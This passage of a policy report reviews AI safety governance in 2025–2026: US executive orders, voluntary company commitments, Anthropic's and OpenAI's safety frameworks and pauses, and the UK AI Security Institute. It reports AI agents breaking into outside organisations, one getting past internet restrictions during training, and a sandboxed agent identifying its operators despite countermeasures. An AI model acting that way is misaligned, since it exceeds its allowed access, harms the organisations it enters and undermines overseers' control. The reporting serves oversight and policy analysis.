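4. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits how officials may read the section, but it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

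The White House finished the detailed framework at the start of August but did not publish it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents. The framework is unclassified, but its threshold for covered models is classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

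OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that all the companies agreed to the arrangement. More than a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) that the White House had still not released the framework.

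Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release.

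Critics objected to the secrecy. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledged that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect, but she pointed out that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Independent researchers could not check where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

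Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried about the choice of trusted partners. In remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, he warned that the government could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. Shortly before the Mythos preview, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had sued to overturn the label.

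### Comparing 2023 and 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 ruled out licensing, which Biden's reporting duty had never included. The larger change was from mandatory reporting to voluntary review. Commerce could have used the Defense Production Act to pursue a company that ignored its survey, whereas Trump's order provides no penalty for a company that declines a review.

Companies may still feel pressure to agree to a review. The federal government buys AI products, and it showed in its dispute with Anthropic that it was willing to shut a developer out of defence work. Executives may not want to risk punishment for refusing a review, though the dispute is not evidence that officials would impose it. But this pressure depends on who is in office and what they want.

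The 2026 framework offers the government more than the 2023 duty in one respect, because it gives officials access to the model itself rather than documents about it. They can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's account of its results. A month of access is probably more useful than a quarterly report for judging cyber capabilities.

In most other respects, the new framework offers less than Biden's order. The order covered planned training runs, and the proposed rule would have given the government notice up to six months ahead. Under the new framework, the review comes when a model is nearly ready for release. The 2023 reporting duty also covered biological weapons, self-replication, the security of model weights and the location of large clusters, while the new benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Biden's definition made no exception for open models, but the 2026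 framework leaves them out. This is a serious gap because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The thresholds also reflect different ideas about which models need attention. The limit of 10²⁶ operations was public, and a company could work out before training whether a model would cross it. But it was a crude measure of danger and would have needed regular updates. A capability benchmark measures danger more directly, but it can only be applied after a model is trained, and in this case the threshold isn't public. Sacks said the framework was meant only for models that bring a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", which would exclude many new versions.

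Responsibility also moved to different agencies. Biden put Commerce in charge of the reporting requirement and gave the testing guidance to NIST, which is part of Commerce. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, with NIST's director in a consulting role. These agencies suit an order on cyber defence, much of which deals with protecting government networks and coordinating fixes for software flaws. Biden's order had also told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using AI to find flaws in government software, so the two presidents differed less on cyber defence than on what to demand from companies.

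The next president could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. That accord is also voluntary and does not make the review a legal duty.

### The text and the activities

As a text, Executive Order 14110 did not survive, and Trump's 2026 order neither restores it nor mentions it by name.

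Mandatory reporting of training runs, computing clusters and test results ended when Biden's order was revoked. Another 498 days passed before Trump issued an order inviting companies to share their models, a gap longer than the life of Biden's order. No presidential order required companies to report this information during that time, but they could still choose to let the government test their models, and the testing institute founded under Biden continued under other names.

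The review that began in 2026 shares one purpose with the old duty, letting the government learn about dangerous capabilities before a model spreads, which is a reason to record a partial return. It is better to count the review as a new and weaker measure from 2 June 2026, because counting it as the old one's survival would hide the gap. The new order also had its own cause, the arrival of Mythos, so its similarity to Biden's order is poor evidence that the earlier win kept having an effect after its repeal.

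It is unclear how much activity the new order has produced. Reporting from August shows that major companies agreed to take part, but the framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many models the government has examined or whether any company changed a release because of what officials found.

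## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Three months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his White House collected voluntary promises from leading AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that these promises stayed in place after Trump revoked the order. Only the companies could withdraw them, though they could also stop keeping them without withdrawing them.

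### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises on 21 July 2023. The text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), contains eight commitments. Five of them bear directly on severe risks. The companies agreed to:

- test their models, with their own staff and outside experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves
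- work towards sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests

The other three cover labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on harms such as discrimination, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

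Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have signed and taken on very few obligations. The White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model by the time Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

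The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. They are unusual among the measures in the record because they could end through success. If a law replaced them, someone simply counting endings would record a loss even though advocates had gained something stronger. The commitments don't specify whether a state law would be enough, so each company can decide for itself whether California's law has released it from some of its promises.

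Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to an AP report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, to coincide with an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

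The companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. A safety framework is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If the company could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

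That last promise went further than both the 2023 text and Biden's order. Neither obliged a company to hold a model back, though the order did require reports.

The Seoul text also repeated all eight White House commitments in nearly the same words. Nine companies had therefore renewed the promises they had made to Biden in a document that did not depend on who was US president.

The Seoul commitments have no end date, but the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. This clause covers every paragraph, including the promise not to develop or deploy certain models. A company can therefore weaken its framework and still comply if it publishes the change and explains why.

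The commitments again left checking largely to the companies. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders would take part in assessing risks. There was already reason to doubt this would be enough. Four leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's testing institute that access.

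### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration produced its own set of promises on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Trump, the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier texts, are not listed.

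Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they must keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
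3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The outside auditor improves on the 2023 text, which named nobody to check most of the promises. But each company works with its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards among themselves.

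The four layers offer less than the earlier promises in two respects. The auditors' findings go to a board committee, and none of the layers includes publishing them, whereas the 2023 signatories had agreed to publish their safety tests. The layers also omit the strongest part of the Seoul text, a threshold at which a company must hold a model back.

The 2023 promises were to end once regulation arrived. The signatories of the 2026 accord committed themselves to the controls whether or not a law required them, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This makes the accord look more durable on paper, but a company that drops it still faces no legal penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*,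 describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator was whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

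The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than fifteen months before. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Security of model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its detailed results. The two figures differ because Palantir scores zero in the first and full marks in the second. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, and testing by red teams averaged 35%.

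The overall average overstates how well companies did on the commitments that matter most to AI safety advocates, because it gives the same weight to supporting education about AI as to testing for biological weapons risks. Companies also averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. Without that commitment, the average falls to about 47%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks, and only they got credit for sharing information with the government. Five of the sixteen companies had published their safety evaluations.

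A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Companies have the best reason to withhold details about weight security, since a detailed description of their defences could help someone steal the weights. But the researchers argue that every weight-security indicator had been met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

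A high score can mislead too, because it does not show that the promise changed anything. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other actions worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

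The study is a limited test of durability because its evidence ends twenty days before Trump took office. It shows how well companies kept their promises while the administration that had asked for them was still in power. Wang and colleagues found that even then nobody was monitoring compliance, and recommended that future commitments include regular public reports on what each company had done.

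### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is one of the clearer cases of influence in the record, because the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the idea before a company adopted it. Anthropic said in remarks for the Bletchley summit that it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy.

The policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), which matched more dangerous capabilities with stricter safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. It repeated the sentence almost word for word in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its account of the policy for the UK government. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the required safeguards more flexible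 but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate ones. A footnote added that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent measures.

A smaller loosening followed in May 2025. Previously, ASL-3 security did not have to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders, on the ground that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

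Version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. The main changes are visible in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | When it lacks the safeguards that a model's capabilities call for | When it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker |
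| Effect of competitors' conduct | From version 2.0, a competitor's weak safeguards could be grounds for lowering Anthropic's own | Decides whether a delay is required |
| When a delay may end | Once adequate safeguards are in place | Once it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, no longer believes it has a significant lead, or has matched its competitors, depending on the case |
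| Standard for future safeguards | Requirements set for each safety level | A strong argument that the risk is acceptable, with no fixed list of controls |
| Public reporting | Key material from capability and safeguards assessments | Risk Reports every three to six months, with mandatory outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's working test for whether a model is "highly capable" is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A less capable model does not trigger either kind of required delay, regardless of its safeguards.

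The new policy also allows Anthropic to go ahead when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high. To do so, it can argue that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. A Risk Report that relies on this argument must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

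Some unconditional promises remain. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. It also agreed to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. Its more ambitious safety goals moved into a public roadmap and are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and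 a lack of effective regulation.

Critics answered that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely agreed, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They doubted that anyone else would make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter argued that if the pause had always depended on other companies adopting similar policies, the original text could have said so. Others disputed that the old promise was unconditional.

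The critics have the stronger argument about what the promise to pause was worth. Such a promise matters most when pausing would let competitors get ahead, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The company acknowledged that no developer had yet had to pause while others went on without strong safeguards, and said it was preparing for that situation because it now looked likely. It therefore withdrew the promise before it had given up much to keep it. Anthropic can point out that it never presented the policy as permanent. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) called it a framework that "will evolve over time". The company also published its reasons for the rewrite, as the Seoul text requires.

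The timing fits this reading but doesn't prove it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automating AI research that would have triggered further requirements. It added that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming harder.

The pause commitment lasted 889 days, almost twice as long as Biden's executive order, even though the order was binding and a voluntary company policy is the easiest kind of measure to undo. But for much of that time the commitment was easy to keep, because the dangerous capabilities that would have made a pause expensive were still some way off.

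The policy also had effects that the rewrite could not reverse. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Those laws turn some of the companies' promises into legal duties.

Anthropic has revised the policy three times since February. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. None of these revisions restored the old pause commitment.

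### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, six months after Anthropic added its footnote, OpenAI made its framework depend partly on competitors. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capabilities, and also during development for "Critical" capabilities. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

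OpenAI attached conditions to that clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI's reasoning resembles Anthropic's. Once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. But since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has required delay only in particular competitive conditions, whereas OpenAI keeps its requirements unless a competitor's release gives it grounds to lower them.

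Under both policies, the least careful developer can weaken another company's commitments. One reckless release could allow OpenAI to relax its requirements, and one competitor without strong safety measures would stop Anthropic's matching commitment from applying. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

This wording may not last either. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

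### The pauses of 2026

Both companies loosened their frameworks, but in the summer of 2026 both stopped some of their work instead of carrying on with training. This suggests that looser frameworks do not lead directly to looser conduct.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it reported in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

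OpenAI's pauses were broader:

- On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.
- On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI recounts in *Path to Astra*.
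- In late September it announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Anthropic's policy almost certainly did not require its pause. It made a delay mandatory only if Anthropic had a highly capable model and either a clear lead or strong evidence that all competitors with such models were safe. With Astra close to release, a clear lead would have been hard to claim, and the attack on Hugging Face weakened the case that OpenAI was safe. The old policy might not have required the pause either, because it required pauses for dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards, and a badly configured test is a different kind of failure.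 Anthropic was using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1.

OpenAI's framework gives more support for its August pauses. It required adequate safeguards during development if Astra might have been at the Critical level, and stopping work that lacked them was a natural way to comply. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. However, the framework did not prescribe the two-week length of the pause, which OpenAI chose itself. The September pause also fits the requirement for safeguards during development, but it followed a containment failure, and OpenAI might well have stopped without any written rule.

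These events count against the simple claim that a company with a weaker written commitment will behave less carefully, but they are much weaker evidence that the commitment doesn't matter. The companies paused after their models had already caused trouble, while the original promise was meant to make them stop before a dangerous model existed. The companies also decided themselves what to pause and when to resume.

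The pauses weaken one part of Anthropic's argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of each other without a binding agreement that the other would do the same. But Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's August pauses lasted only weeks. That sets a leading developer back far less than waiting, with no time limit, until it has solved an open safety problem, which Anthropic's original promise could have required.

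## The UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute

The companies' promises left most of the checking to the companies themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, can do some of it. Its staff test advanced models and try to break their safeguards. Ministers created the institute without a statute, but it has kept working through two changes of prime minister, under several names.

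### Four names under three prime ministers

| Name | From | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Rishi Sunak |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 | Sunak |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Sunak, then Keir Starmer from July 2024 |
| AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | Starmer, then Andy Burnham from July 2026 |

Sunak's government gave the first taskforce £100 million to help Britain build and adopt foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and to make them safe. Testing became the main work later in 2023. The AI Security Institute gives November 2023 as its founding date, which is the better starting point for counting it as a safety policy win because the original taskforce was partly an industrial programme.

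None of the institute's four names was introduced when a new prime minister took office. Labour kept the Conservatives' name for seven months after winning the 2024 election. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed it 25 days after Trump returned to office and three days after an international AI summit in Paris. At the summit, the US vice president, JD Vance, had told delegates that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The timing suggests that ministers were thinking more about Washington than about their predecessors, though Kyle did not give that as a reason.

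### What left the remit and what entered it

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, from any country.

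The institute kept its research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Kyle raised loss of control only at the end of the letter, where he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not just from people misusing them.

In a written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better description of "the priorities they have always focussed on". That plays down a change, because the institute's original plan for evaluations had included societal impacts alongside misuse and loss of control. But bias is a concern of AI ethics, and AI safety advocates had not campaigned for the institute so that it would study bias, so they lost very little by this report's definition of a policy win.

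The additions, such as research on how AI assists fraud, could have displaced more of the research on whether AI systems will escape human control. A growing institute can do both, but one with a fixed budget would have had to choose.

### Money, staff and published work

The institute grew after the renaming. In May 2024 the government put its technical staff at just over 30. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to a speech by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

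Its budget is harder to determine because ministers often announce totals that cover several programmes. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an AP report, puts the American counterpart's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million a year for the institute. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. How much that adds each year depends on the period it covers. A month later Burnham's office cited a larger figure of £500 million, which also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

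The institute's published work gives the best view of what happened to the testing itself. In December 2025 it issued its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on evaluations of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The series therefore runs straight through the renaming. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the technology department's announcement, lists some of the results:

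- Models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025.
- In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time.
- The time that testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.
- Every system still had some weakness that testers could exploit.

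An institute that had stopped doing safety work would have struggled to produce such a series. Of the six signs of survival, money, staff and output improved after February 2025, the remit shifted, and the institute still had no legal force.

### Retreat or cover

Some evidence supports reading the new name as a retreat from safety. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, names weapons, cyberattacks and crime as the institute's concerns but omits loss of control. The government announced the name alongside an agreement under which Anthropic would help it use AI in public services, and presented both as a way to raise growth. In the speech that introduced the name, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists".

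The other reading is that the work stayed the same and "security" was a name under which it could survive in a less friendly climate. Kyle promised in the announcement that the work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the body since it was a taskforce, said its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle also said, in the same Munich speech in which he dismissed the doomsayers, that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control".

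These assurances are weak evidence, since ministers would have offered them in either case. The institute's later work is better evidence. Its website still describes that work as "AI safety and security research". According to the institute, a coalition it leads had raised £27 million by February 2026 for the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. In April 2026 the institute published work on when and why models act against their users' intentions. That month its engineers also described placing an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite the engineers' initial countermeasures.

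This record fits the second reading much better. A government retreating from AI safety would have had no reason to pay for alignment research, which has less to do with fraud prevention than almost anything else the institute does. The published figures do not break down spending by risk, so loss of control may now get a smaller share of a bigger budget. But advocates wanted a state body that could study these dangers with real access to models, and they still had one in 2026.

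### No statutory powers and no AI bill

The institute cannot demand a model, delay a release or order a developer to fix what its testers find. Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such regulation might have changed this, but eighteen months later there was no bill. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a regulator with licensing powers in the institute's place, writes that the government had also promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one.

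The attack on Hugging Face reopened the question of whether voluntary commitments were sufficient. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government still thought they were or was considering statutory requirements. In his October speech, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which does not commit it to any specific legislation.

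The one bill that Burnham promoted at the end of November, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would protect organisations that people might use AI to attack, but it would not regulate the companies that train AI models. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the bill would tighten cyber rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours.

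The missing bill adds nothing to any of the four scores because no government adopted it, but its absence does affect the institute's durability. A statute could have protected the institute from a hostile minister and given it a right of access to models. For now, both its protection and its access depend on goodwill.

### The access dispute of September 2026

At first, most of the developers that had promised the institute pre-release access to their models were slow to provide it. Pre-release testing had become routine by 2026, though it was still voluntary, and the institute then lost some of this access within a month.

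In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the story with Burnham in Parliament. The government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

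Later that month Politico reported a broader cause. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the episode as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

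The official's account is hard to reconcile with the testing of Astra before its release, unless American testers had already finished with that model or the policy was newer than he suggested. The news was also badly timed for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week asking other governments to give the institute a leading role in AI safety.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so that developers could again share models with the institute before release without displeasing the administration. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it relayed the Telegraph's story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times. Companies allowed to share their models are also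 not obliged to do so.

The public part of the dispute lasted about five weeks, from the first report about Anthropic to the reversal. During that time, the institute's remit, staff and budget did not change, and British ministers made no decision against it. An office in another country made a request of two companies, and at least one appears to have complied. The institute's core work had suffered less from the earlier changes of governing party and name.

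Legislation would only partly solve this. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argued in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That would give developers a reason to cooperate, but an American company facing a British duty and a conflicting White House request might delay its British launch. Taylor's October feature, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

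### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors warned the prime minister about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. This was the danger that worried AI safety advocates most. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", a passage Reuters quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

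Inc. Russia describes the directors' evidence more fully. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that produced almost six eight-hour working days' worth of output each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors warned that even partial automation is dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

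The letter also had two caveats: shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and many of the figures came from the developers' own assessments. The second shows how much the institute still depends on the companies it studies. The directors pointed out that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. A body that relies mainly on pre-release testing for access could learn about such models late or not at all.

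As a remedy, they promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

Burnham had the letter published the next day and made it the focus of his appearance before a committee of senior MPs. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. After this, it would be hard to argue that the renaming had taken loss of control off the institute's agenda. But the prime minister's attention is not guaranteed by law, and his successor could ignore the next letter.

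### The summits after Bletchley

Burnham's plan for the G20 follows three years in which international meetings on AI moved away from safety, at least in their titles. Sunak hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The meeting in Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks, was called the AI Seoul Summit. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit a year later. The network of national testing bodies also dropped "safety" from its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and by February 2026 was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

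The summits' titles deserve more weight than the institute's name, because a summit has no research programme that could continue unchanged under a new title. Its agenda is most of what it produces, and hosts who focus on investment and public benefits leave less time for severe risks. An advocate who counted the four summits as equal wins would overstate the later ones.

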